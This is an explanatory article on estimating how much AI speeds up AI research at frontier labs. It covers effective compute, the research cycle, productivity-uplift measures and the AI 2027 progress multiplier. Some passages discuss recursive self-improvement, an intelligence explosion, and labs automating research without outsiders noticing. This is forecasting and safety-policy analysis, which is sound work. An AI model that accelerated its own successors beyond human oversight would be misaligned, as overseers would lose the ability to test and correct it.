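# How much AI speeds up AI research inside frontier labs: estimating the progress multiplier

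## How AI companies make progress and where AI now helps

Companies that build advanced AI systems use those systems to help build the next ones. AI writes their code, runs many of their experiments, monitors training and sometimes suggests what to try next. The progress multiplier is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a leading company's improvement of its methods, compared with the same researchers working without AI. Forecasters use it to estimate how soon much stronger systems will arrive, and it affects when a company's own rules call for stricter safeguards. Nobody can observe the multiplier directly, and published figures differ widely, largely because researchers measured different things under similar names. Telling those things apart requires some knowledge of how AI companies make progress.

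A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. No official list exists. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, covers the five developers with the most computing power: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX), Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier AI division. These aren't necessarily the developers with the best models, but the two groups overlap heavily. The labs also use new models internally before anyone outside can. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a lab could therefore automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

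### More compute and better algorithms

A lab can make a better model by using more computing power, or "compute", to train it. Training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. Researchers measure training compute by the total number of arithmetic operations performed, called floating-point operations (FLOP). A lab can also make algorithmic progress, which means finding better methods that produce a more capable model with the same amount of compute.

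The name is a little misleading because it covers more than algorithms. Epoch AI counts any change that lowers the training compute a lab needs to reach a given level of capability. This includes the switch from LSTMs, an older neural network design, to the Transformer behind today's chatbots. It also includes training models to reason before they answer, and cleaner training data, which may account for most of the gains. Some authors call it "software progress."

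Effective compute combines the two sources by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Suppose a lab trains its new model with 3 times as much compute as its last one, and its researchers have found methods that reach any given capability with a third of the compute. Effective compute has then grown 3 × 3 = 9 times, and the new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods on 9 times the compute. The progress multiplier measures only how much sooner the researchers found the better methods because AI helped them, so buying more chips for the training run does not raise it.

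This accounting assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every model size, which is doubtful. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared older and newer designs at several scales. In their experiments, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and about 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. If gains grow like this, a lab that only trains bigger models will seem to have made algorithmic progress even if nobody has discovered anything new. Epoch AI finds the result suggestive but notes that the study extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes new algorithms in *An Alien Mind* (2026) largely as discoveries that researchers make on the way to larger scale, and says that meaningful algorithmic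 progress tends to go with access to compute.

One reason for that link is that finding better methods takes compute. Experiment compute is the computing power a lab uses to test research ideas, as opposed to training its main models or serving them to customers. Labs appear to spend a lot on it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. The remainder includes experiments, but also generating artificial training data and training models that were never released. These figures are also shares of spending rather than of computing operations, and experiments use chips less efficiently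 than a big training run does, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and hardware sits idle between runs.

Two short equations in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) keep these quantities apart:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with β and λ greater than zero

Here Y is a model's capability, C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of the lab's methods, so A × C is effective compute. E is experiment compute. Dividing the second equation by A gives the percentage rate at which methods improve, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiment compute raises that rate and better existing methods lower it, so a lab must keep adding experiment compute to improve its methods at a steady percentage rate. The paper's name for A is the "algorithmic multiplier", which is easy to confuse with the progress multiplier. A is the level of efficiency a lab has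 reached, while the progress multiplier compares the lab's speed of progress with and without AI.

The second equation does not include researchers, which is a large simplification when estimating the multiplier. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats research and development as depending on both labor and compute. AI assistance mostly adds labor, and one of the main disputes about the multiplier is how far extra labor can make up for scarce experiment compute.

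### One turn of the research cycle

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers how they work. They described a loop of forming a hypothesis, running an experiment, looking at the result, and repeating. One of them had spent at least a month implementing variants of "sparse attention". Attention is the part of a Transformer that relates each word in a text to the others. Comparing every pair of words takes a lot of compute in long texts, so sparse attention skips many of the pairs. A researcher at a frontier lab might, for example, start with the hypothesis that a new variant would save compute without making the model worse.

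The cycle starts with choosing which of dozens of ideas to pursue. This choice draws on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. It needs people but almost no compute. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed the importance of planning and hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest this part was quick.

A researcher has to fit a new component into the lab's existing training code and get it working. All eight interviewees described engineering and debugging as time-consuming in 2024, and the senior ones still did this work themselves. With the worst bugs, the program runs to the end without an error message but gives wrong results.

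Then the experiment has to run, and here compute and waiting come in. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, sketch a typical month at a lab. Each team does very small warm-up runs to catch bugs, and roughly one small-scale training run a week. While one team is writing code or studying its results, other teams' experiments occupy the chips, so little compute goes to waste. People, on the other hand, do wait for their results. Somebody must also watch the runs and restore them when they go wrong, which is tedious enough that Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of more than sixty research tasks, gives it a subcategory of its own. (Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume that most of a lab's compute goes into its big ongoing training run. Denain and Wu's spending estimates point the other way, at least if one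 counts only the runs behind released models.)

Suppose the model with the new attention mechanism scores slightly worse than the old one. Someone has to judge whether the idea is bad, the researcher picked the wrong settings, or there is a bug. One of Owen's interviewees saw this as a particular difficulty with delegating to AI, because when an agent reports that a method failed, the researcher still has to decide whether to give up on the method or suspect the agent's code.

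If the result looks good, the lab tries the idea on larger models. Small tests are an imperfect guide to large ones, and another interviewee mentioned training methods that had never worked on small models but did on big ones. Epoch AI observes that a risky idea costs far more when it fails in a very large run, which may push the richest labs towards methods they already trust. The lab combines the ideas that pass these tests in its main training run, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Even then, the outcome is uncertain. Pachocki calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

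Kokotajlo and Lifland divide all this work into experiment selection, which covers choosing ideas and interpreting results, and experiment implementation, which covers coding, running and monitoring. They expected AI to take over implementation first, because it is easier to check whether a program works than whether an experiment was worth doing, which makes it easier to train models for implementation. However, faster coding shortens only part of the cycle. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews by Forethought, researchers considered the extreme case of a lab with as much AI labor as it could want. They thought the time experiments take would still limit progress, although AI could probably get more out of each experiment, for instance by designing it better or stopping it early.

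### From chat assistants to agents

AI has entered this cycle in stages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives dates for the company's own staff. Until 2023 they wrote code by hand. Over the next two years they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted them into their editors. From 2025 they had coding agents, programs in which a model edits files itself, and by mid-2026 these agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. METR tracks the change with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes about half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, and the model may finish sooner. For software tasks, the time horizon was about four minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

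By September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had an "automated research intern", which *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At the start of the year, OpenAI's researchers used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August they also relied on them heavily for technical help and for monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. AI had taken on work in the middle of the research cycle, while people still chose the priorities at the start and decided at the end which results to trust and scale up.

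### Recursive self-improvement

If AI took over the two ends as well, it would run the whole loop. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and said in June 2026 that it had not reached that point. People also use the term for the progress leading up to that point, since a weaker form of the feedback already exists. Today's model helps researchers find better methods, those methods go into the next model, and that model helps more.

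Chan and colleagues explain why this loop could be fast when it runs through software. A lab can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes years of manufacturing and construction to put to use. They call the extreme outcome an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of advances into months or less. They also list obstacles that could prevent it: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute, models need data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and long training runs can't be rushed. The progress multiplier describes the loop at an earlier stage, when people are still involved, and its size is evidence about how much those obstacles matter in practice.

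To forecast AI progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long human researchers alone would need to get from one level of AI capability to the next, then divide that time by the multiplier. If people would need six years and AI makes algorithmic progress three times as fast, the step takes two years. With a multiplier of 1.5, it takes four. Because AI also improves during that time, they let the multiplier rise, which brings the forecast date closer still.

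Safety decisions also depend on how much of a company's research a new model could take over. Faster progress leaves less time to test models and fix their problems, and a model that can do AI research might speed up the development of its own successors. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very low risk of this kind because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. By then the model had reached the top of the scale on most of the tests meant to settle the question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members.

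## What the progress multiplier measures

The term "progress multiplier" comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and several co-authors released in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company with the world's leading AI, as its systems take over more of its research. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, meaning AI that does all research coding as well as the best engineer, but faster and in many copies. By December it has superintelligence. The median estimates for each stage in *Takeoff Forecast* add up to more than a century of work for human researchers without AI help, using the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain the faster pace with a multiplier that starts at 5 with the superhuman coder, passes 25 once AI can do the whole research job, and keeps rising. They replaced the forecasting model at the end of 2025, but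 their definition of the multiplier doesn't depend on any of these numbers.

### Two versions of one lab

The progress multiplier is the number of weeks the leading AI project would need, without using AI, to make as much algorithmic progress as it makes in one week with its normal use of AI. The comparison assumes that the project's compute doesn't increase by much in either case. A multiplier of 1 means AI makes no difference. At 1.5, people alone would need a week and a half to make the progress the lab now makes in a week.

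Counting in weeks avoids having to choose a scale, a choice that would change the answer. Suppose a lab makes its methods 8 times as efficient in a year with AI, but would have made them only twice as efficient without it. This could count as 3 times as much progress (three doublings against one), 4 times (8 against 2) or 7 times (a gain of 7 against a gain of 1). The multiplier is the number of years the lab would need without AI to make its methods 8 times as efficient, which depends on how fast the easy ideas run out.

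An equation from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes this exact. With A again for the efficiency of a lab's methods, and R for the research input it gets from people, AI and compute together:

dA/dt = R × A^(1−β)

If β is 0, every doubling of efficiency takes the same time, and the lab without AI reaches an efficiency of 8 in three years. If β is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the lab without AI needs 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 years. Whatever β is, N equals the factor by which AI raised R, as long as R holds steady over the period. Both versions of the lab work through the same increasingly hard ideas, so the difficulty cancels out.

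Kokotajlo and Lifland count compute bottlenecks in the progress multiplier but deliberately leave out the slowdown from using up easy ideas. Their forecast accounts for that slowdown in its estimate of how long people alone would need.

The short definition compares a lab with one that uses no AI to speed up algorithmic progress, while the version phrased as a question to researchers compares it with one that has no "post-2024 AIs" but can still use older tools. If the assistants of 2024 made a lab 10% faster than it would be with no AI, and today's make it twice as fast as it would be with no AI, the multiplier is 2 under the short definition and about 1.8 under the longer one. The gap is small, but it is as large as some of the effects people reported in the early years.

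### What the lab without AI keeps

The version of the lab without AI assistance still has AI models, since it builds them and its researchers experiment on them. Kokotajlo and Lifland also let it use AI in a "static role" in training, such as generating synthetic data or serving as the large model that a smaller one learns to imitate (distillation). It may not use AI to improve the training process, come up with or rank ideas, or implement experiments. For example, if the staff have written a procedure in which a model produces practice problems for its successor, both versions of the lab may run it, but only the version with AI assistance may ask an agent to debug it or design a better one.

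The multiplier is meant to cover only the kinds of work that human researchers do now. If a stronger model produces better practice problems through the same procedure, both versions of the lab benefit and the multiplier does not change, even though one AI system has helped to improve the next. The multiplier therefore leaves out part of the feedback that people mean when they talk about recursive self-improvement.

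The comparison lab also needs a staff and a supply of chips. If these match what the company has today, the multiplier could change without any change in the AI. Suppose a company's AI is so good that the company makes 6 units of progress a month with either 1,000 researchers or 250. If 1,000 researchers without AI would make 2 units and 250 would make 1, the company could raise its multiplier from 3 to 6 by dismissing 750 people. If AI is better than people at using large amounts of compute, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect, adding chips would also raise the multiplier.

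Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore fix both quantities at what OpenBrain would have if existing growth trends continued and nobody automated research. Strictly speaking, a real company's multiplier compares these reference researchers using that company's AI to the same researchers without it. The comparison assumes that any hypothetical newcomers get time to learn how the company works. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this approach the "least bad solution" they have found and admit that it makes the number less relevant to any particular company.

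The complication probably matters little for present-day labs. The wording for researchers refers only to "your company", and a company still hiring at its usual rate has roughly the staff it would have had anyway. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes this is still roughly true of Anthropic. It would stop being true if a lab cut researchers, or hired far fewer, because AI could do their work.

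Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest letting computing power and the largest training run each grow by only perhaps 1%, enough to try out improved algorithms but not enough to make progress by training something bigger. They concede that this limit may be too strict and that the line is hard to draw cleanly. Even a fixed supply of chips can test more ideas as methods improve because, as Forethought notes, better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient as well as training runs.

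Another problem is that the two versions of the lab would work on different things. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a lab where coding is easy and plentiful to shift towards research that needs little compute, such as elaborate scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools and organizes its work. Without AI, researchers might have spent those months on a better training method. The two labs would end up with different systems, each better at some things, and more time would not make their results the same.

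Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce all such differences to a single dimension by fiat. One way to do this is to measure each advance by the compute it saves in reaching a given capability, as Epoch AI does. This works even for ideas as different as filtering the training data and changing how a Transformer keeps track of word order, but the result still depends on which capability one picks. Kokotajlo and Lifland are interested in how fast AI gets better at AI research. A lab whose models improved greatly at coding but not at medicine would therefore get a higher multiplier on their measure than on one that weighted all subjects equally.

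### Overall progress

AI assistance does not directly enlarge training runs, so its effect on overall progress is smaller than the multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to training compute. If that is right, a multiplier of 3 would only double the overall pace.

People confuse overall progress with algorithmic progress even when given a definition. For a forecasting survey, METR (2025) worked with outside experts to define a "3X acceleration of progress" as a speed-up in the growth of effective compute, which includes larger training runs as well as better methods. Some of the forecasters' written explanations suggested that they had understood it differently. A forecaster who read "progress" as algorithmic progress alone would have been forecasting a much easier target, because tripling the overall pace through better methods alone takes a multiplier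 of 5, assuming that methods and compute each contribute half of progress.

### Acceleration over time

The multiplier compares a lab with a hypothetical version of itself at the same moment. Acceleration compares it with its own past, whatever caused the change. For algorithmic progress, the two are related by a simple identity, in which "unaided pace" means the pace the lab would manage without AI:

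acceleration = (unaided pace now ÷ unaided pace then) × (multiplier now ÷ multiplier then)

Overall progress can accelerate while the progress multiplier stays at 1. For example, suppose a lab's researchers use no AI. In one year, the lab doubles its training compute and its researchers double the efficiency of its methods, so effective compute grows 4x. The next year, the lab rents a much larger data center and training compute grows 8x. Methods again double in efficiency, so effective compute grows 16x. That is four doublings, up from two the year before, so overall progress is twice as fast even though AI contributed nothing to the research in either year.

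The lab could also have used the new chips for experiments. Say its researchers now test so many more ideas that efficiency grows 4x in a year instead of 2x. Algorithmic progress itself is then twice as fast, but the multiplier is still 1, because the comparison lab gets the same chips and would have done just as well. Someone who saw only the lab's results might well credit AI for the speedup.

New ideas can have the same effect as new chips. Epoch AI fitted trends to four measures of AI capability, and three showed strong evidence of a speed-up relative to a straight line through the data since 2023. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. That approach would have sped up progress whether or not AI had helped anyone find it. A speed-up in the trend is therefore weak evidence about the multiplier until researchers have ruled out other causes.

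Conversely, AI can be speeding up research even when the trend is steady. Suppose a lab's staff and chips are fixed and β is 1 in the equation above. Once the lab's methods are twice as efficient, the same staff without AI can improve them at only half the earlier percentage rate. If AI by then doubles the lab's research input, the rate stays the same. Acceleration is 1x, but the multiplier is 2x because the lab would progress half as fast without AI. After efficiency doubles again, the multiplier has to reach 4x to maintain that rate.

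Real labs have not held their inputs fixed. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that before AI contributed much, growth in staff and compute made up for ideas getting harder to find. If AI then pushes progress above its old rate, the lab also uses up the easy ideas faster, and AI's contribution has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. *When Decades Become Days*, Second Thoughts' commentary on *AI 2027*, explains that the scenario's 2,500-fold speedup is relative to what people could manage without AI at that future point, when they may have run short of easy improvements, and not to today's pace.

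The best-known recent figure measures acceleration in capabilities. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. To get a multiplier from this, one has to decide how much of the change AI caused, separate better methods from bigger training runs, and account for any help AI was already giving in the earlier period. If the multiplier was 1.2 in that period, and AI alone has since doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the multiplier is now 2.4.

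Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress." According to Cotra, a doubling of the overall rate of progress meets it only if AI's automation of research could plausibly have caused the doubling, as opposed to growth in compute or other inputs. The doubling is measured against the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, so the multiplier in the baseline period is close to 1.

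### Where the definition strains

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that AI will eventually discover things that human civilization never could have, much as people have discovered things that chimpanzees never could. For such discoveries, no number of weeks without AI would equal a week with it, so the multiplier would be infinite. They say they aren't sure how to handle this, but they suggest reading a figure like 1,000,000x as a loose blend of some fields where AI is 1,000 times as fast and others where the multiplier is infinite. The blend can't be an ordinary average, because an ordinary average that includes infinity is infinite.

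Reducing progress to one dimension handles the milder cases. Suppose AI finds a training method that no person would have thought of, and it saves a fifth of the compute. The lab without AI could save that fifth by any method, and N is the time that would take. This works until AI reaches a capability that people could never reach on their own. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and never play as well as the top computer programs. This is a serious problem for their superintelligence numbers, but a much smaller one for estimates of what AI does for a lab today.

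A more practical worry is that researchers who have worked through agents for a year may have forgotten how parts of the code work, or never have read them. If the tools disappeared, the lab might run at a fifth of its normal speed for a month, then settle at half speed as people relearned the job. The multiplier would be 5 by the first measurement and 2 by the second. Kokotajlo and Lifland give hypothetical new hires time to adapt but do not discuss existing staff who lose their tools. Since their reference lab has the staff it would have had if nobody had automated research, it is more natural to assume that those staff are used to working without automation, which gives the lower figure. An outage at a lab that depends on agents would instead measure how dependent it has become.

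No leading lab can run the comparison properly, because it would have to give up its best tools for months while its competitors kept theirs. Taking AI away from half the teams would not help much. Those teams would still use code that agents had written for the others and hear about the others' findings, and the two groups would compete for the same chips. Small experiments on separate tasks avoid some of these problems, but they measure how fast people finish tasks rather than how fast a lab's methods improve. An earlier year of the same lab is also a poor substitute, because its staff, its chips and the difficulty of the remaining ideas were all different.

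So every published multiplier depends on someone's judgment of what would have happened without AI. Better access to a lab narrows the range of estimates, but nobody can observe the same lab working without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic, which used internal data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR reported that much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

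## The different things "productivity uplift" can mean

Companies usually report how much more productive AI makes their staff, rather than a progress multiplier. In April 2026 Anthropic put the "productivity uplift" from its Mythos Preview model at about 4x, at first without explaining what it had measured. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt responded that the phrase could mean at least four things. By the measure Greenblatt prefers, Anthropic's figure was probably closer to 1.55x, though this was a low-confidence guess.

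### Four ways to count

Greenblatt prefers serial labor acceleration, which is the X at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and having all its employees work X times as fast without it. The extra speed applies to thinking, writing and meetings as well as coding, and is assumed not to burn anyone out. The company considers only productivity and ignores any effect on safety.

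Parallel labor acceleration is how many times larger a company's staff would have to be for the company to be indifferent between having that larger staff without AI and its current staff with AI. This assumes the added employees have the same mix of skills as the current staff and already know how the company works.

Current work acceleration, which involves no trade, is how many times as long the company would take without AI to do exactly what it did last week.

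The last notion is the fraction of work done by AI, such as its share of new lines of code. There are several ways to count this fraction. Greenblatt points out that people may spend a lot of time learning enough about a problem to tell an AI what to do, and it isn't obvious whose work that is.

The baseline also varies. In Greenblatt's questions, the comparison company has only the models of 2020, while in Greenblatt's earlier *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, it has whatever AI was publicly available in January 2023. Under the earlier definition, staff also have about six months to get used to new AI systems before anyone judges how much the systems help.

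A reader of the Redwood Research post objected that current work acceleration and the fraction of work done by AI are close to useless, because both ignore how AI changes what a company works on. The reader thought the serial and parallel versions were better but imperfect. Writing code by hand takes more effort, so even a company of very fast programmers without AI would write less code than a company with AI and do more of other things. Comparing the two companies then requires judging whose work is worth more.

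### Speed and value

Current work acceleration is how much faster people complete tasks with AI. Serial labor acceleration is closer to how much more valuable the resulting work is. METR surveyed technical workers about both in early 2026. It asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, which is serial labor acceleration for one person. It also asked how many copies of themselves, again without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, which is the parallel version. Median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x, compared with 3x for speed.

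METR had expected speed to be higher, because AI changes which tasks people choose. When AI makes a task faster, people do it more often, including in many cases where it wasn't worth the time before. METR's example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the speed gain is large, but the dashboard isn't very important to the project.

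A research note by METR (2026) therefore separates speed on old tasks, which people would do without AI, from speed on new tasks, which they choose once they have it. In one example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), which take five. AI then cuts a pull request to one hour. Before AI, the engineer produced 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day. The same work now takes 4.8 hours, so speed on old tasks is 1.67x. With AI, the engineer produces 4 of each in a day, which would have taken 24 hours before, so speed on new tasks is 3x. If documents and pull requests are most useful in balance (METR multiplies the two quantities and takes the square root), the day's work is worth 2.24 times as much as before.

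The value gain falls between the two speeds. The engineer could have kept the old mix and done more of it, so the new mix must be at least as good. But any work the engineer added only because AI made it faster was a worse use of time than the alternatives before AI, so counting it at the hours it would have taken then overstates its value. Economists have known the same result since the 1920s from studying the cost of living, where shoppers buy more of whatever gets cheaper.

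The ordering depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task and choosing their work accordingly. METR notes that the order can reverse if they misjudge this or use AI partly for practice. The proof in *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) also assumes that twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much. The philosopher Toby Ord criticized METR's assumptions about value. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, METR's economists acknowledged that they had simplified but said the main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

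### One researcher's week

A hypothetical researcher works 40 hours a week. Before she had AI, she ran two experiments a week, each of which took 12 hours to plan and interpret and 8 hours to code. Her team values each experiment at 20 points, so she produced one point per hour. With AI, she codes each experiment in 2 hours. She uses the 12 hours she saves each week to run extra checks on her results and build a dashboard for browsing them.

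| Task in the week with AI | Hours it would take without AI | Hours it takes with AI | Value in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and interpreting two experiments | 24 | 24 | 40, including the code |
| Coding the two experiments | 16 | 4 | counted above |
| Extra checks | 40 | 8 | 15 |
| Dashboard | 160 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 240 | 40 | 60 |

All of the following figures describe this one week:

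| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on tasks that used AI | 216 hours ÷ 16 hours | 13.5x |
| Current work acceleration (speed on new tasks) | 240 hours ÷ 40 hours | 6x |
| Value gain | 60 points ÷ 40 points | 1.5x |
| Speed on old tasks | 40 hours ÷ 28 hours | 1.4x |
| Share of work done by AI | 216 hours ÷ 240 hours | 90% |

Her serial labor acceleration is also 1.5x. Without AI, she would need 60 hours to run the three experiments that produce 60 points, so she would have to work 1.5 times as fast to fit them into her week. This assumes that her third idea is as good as the first two and that the lab has chips to test it.

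Most of the gap between 6x and 1.5x comes from the dashboard, which accounts for two-thirds of the hours she would have needed without AI but only a twelfth of the value. If she had skipped it and gone home four hours early, her speed on new tasks would have been 2.2x instead of 6x, and her team would have lost 5 points out of 60. METR's survey report has a similar case, in which an academic spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. This makes the week's speed gain 3.9x even if AI helps with nothing else.

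METR calls something people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them started building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. The apps took minutes instead of months, but they think it would be a mistake to conclude that his productivity had massively increased. He had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that he didn't think they were worth the effort. With tasks like these, the speedup can exceed the gain in value by any factor.

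There is some evidence that real work has shifted in this way. Some developers in a METR trial said they attempted different types of tasks with AI agents, to take advantage of what the agents do well (METR, 2026). Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Their examples included interactive data dashboards.

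Published speed gains often cover only the tasks that used AI, as in the 13.5x above. METR (2026) had a language model read records of seven METR employees' sessions with a coding agent from January 2026 and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, but they excluded all work those employees did without the agent.

One remedy is to weight tasks by how people spent their time before AI, but this works poorly if the categories are broad. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that Claude raises productivity by about 17% across the economy. They started from a standard list of job tasks and applied a time saving of 80%, based on real conversations with Claude. METR suspects this is too high because, within each category, people bring Claude the cases where it helps most. Windfall Trust finds METR's examples, translation and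 memo writing, unconvincing because a chatbot can do both from start to finish. This selection problem is probably worse for a category as broad as "research coding", which covers both throwaway plots and the code for the main training run.

Another remedy is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant tried to make the same training script run faster, so nobody could switch to something easier. Participants with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up between the two models. Fixing the task eliminates Cadillac tasks, but it also leaves out whatever people gain by choosing better work.

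### More people or faster people

Having ten times the staff speeds up research less than having the same staff work ten times as fast, because in much of research each step depends on the result of the one before. Someone who works ten times as fast finishes every step done by a person in a tenth of the time. Nine more colleagues can start other projects, but they can't do much to help with a step that has to wait for the previous one.

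A larger staff also has to coordinate. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and a hundred form 4,950. Separate groups may discover the same thing several times, and managers have more projects to compare before deciding which should get chips. The larger staff and the faster one have the same supply of chips, so scarce chips don't explain the difference between them.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare imaginary AI companies with different numbers of staff working at different speeds. Their numbers imply that hiring more staff is worth roughly the same as a speed increase equal to the growth in staff raised to the power of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people, and to the power of 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Ten times the staff is therefore worth about as much as a 5x increase in speed at an exponent of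 0.7, but only about 2x at 0.3. These exponents are assumptions for a thought experiment, and nobody has measured them at a frontier lab.

The same AI system will therefore have a higher parallel figure than serial figure. If everyone at a lab had a week like the invented researcher's and the gains simply added up, serial labor acceleration would be 1.5x. To match that by hiring, the lab would need about 1.8 times as many people if the exponent is 0.7, and about 3.9 times as many if it is 0.3. METR expected this difference in its survey, but people's answers about copies of themselves weren't clearly higher than their answers about months. Either they thought a few copies would be easy to coordinate, or they didn't distinguish the two questions carefully.

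### When AI does 90% of the work

AI doing 90% of the work would let people get through ten times as much if AI's share took up none of their time and the work were the same as before.

Neither is true of the invented researcher. She spends 16 of her 40 hours telling AI what to do and checking the results, and counting that time lowers the speed gain from 10x to 6x. The work has also changed. Most of the 216 hours credited to AI went to a dashboard and to checks she would not have run by hand. Valuing that work at what it was actually worth lowers the gain to 1.5x.

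There is also a limit to how much AI coding can speed up her old tasks. Coding took 16 of her 40 hours before AI. If AI wrote all of her experiment code instantly and perfectly, her two experiments would still take 24 hours, so she would be 1.67 times as fast at those tasks.

In another post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that a company where AI writes 90% of the code probably gets much less than a 10x boost to its engineers' productivity, and perhaps less than 2x, because AI makes low-value code easy to produce. A reader objected that good companies review code before accepting it, so Greenblatt could only be right if the quality of accepted code had dropped sharply. But code can be correct and well written and still not matter much, since a reviewer who approves a dashboard is confirming that it works and may have no opinion on whether anyone needed it.

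### Work that was impossible before

Speed measures can also understate the uplift. METR acknowledges that they may leave out more valuable tasks that AI makes possible. Speed on old tasks excludes anything new. If someone could never have done a new task without AI, the speedup on it has no sensible value, and they may leave it out when answering a survey. Measuring hours also doesn't capture improvements in quality.

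Anthropic's employees described work that wouldn't have happened without AI. A backend engineer built a complex user interface that surprised the company's designers. Another engineer said that building something, scheduling meetings and revising it used to take a couple of weeks, but could now be done with colleagues in a session of a couple of hours. A researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to explore different approaches to the same problem. These examples may well be worth more than a dashboard that also wouldn't have been built otherwise.

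Cunningham and Whitfill's reasoning about the personal apps implies a limit on the value of the invented researcher's extra checks and dashboard, at least in some cases. Without AI, she produced a point an hour, and the checks would have taken her 40 hours. If she had known they were worth more than 40 points, she would have done them by hand. By the same logic, the dashboard can't be worth more than 160 points. If both were worth the maximum, her week would be worth 240 points and her value gain would be 6x, equal to her speedup on new tasks.

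The limit doesn't apply if she had no idea how useful the checks would be, if the results were useful only when they arrived quickly, or if she couldn't have done the work in any amount of time. The last exception matters less for a company than for one person, because an engineer who can't build an interface has colleagues who can. Those colleagues would also be faster in the comparison that defines serial labor acceleration.

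AI could also make a whole line of research much faster. Suppose a lab divides its time equally between two kinds of research that serve the same goal, and AI makes one of them 30 times as fast but doesn't help with the other. The lab would complete its original mix of work 1.9 times as fast. If the two kinds are fully interchangeable, the lab can move everyone to the faster one and get a speedup of up to 30x, until it runs short of ideas or chips. If it needs both in fixed proportions, the speedup remains 1.9x. METR doesn't know which case AI research resembles, so it estimates the value of additional code under a range of assumptions about how far code can replace other work.

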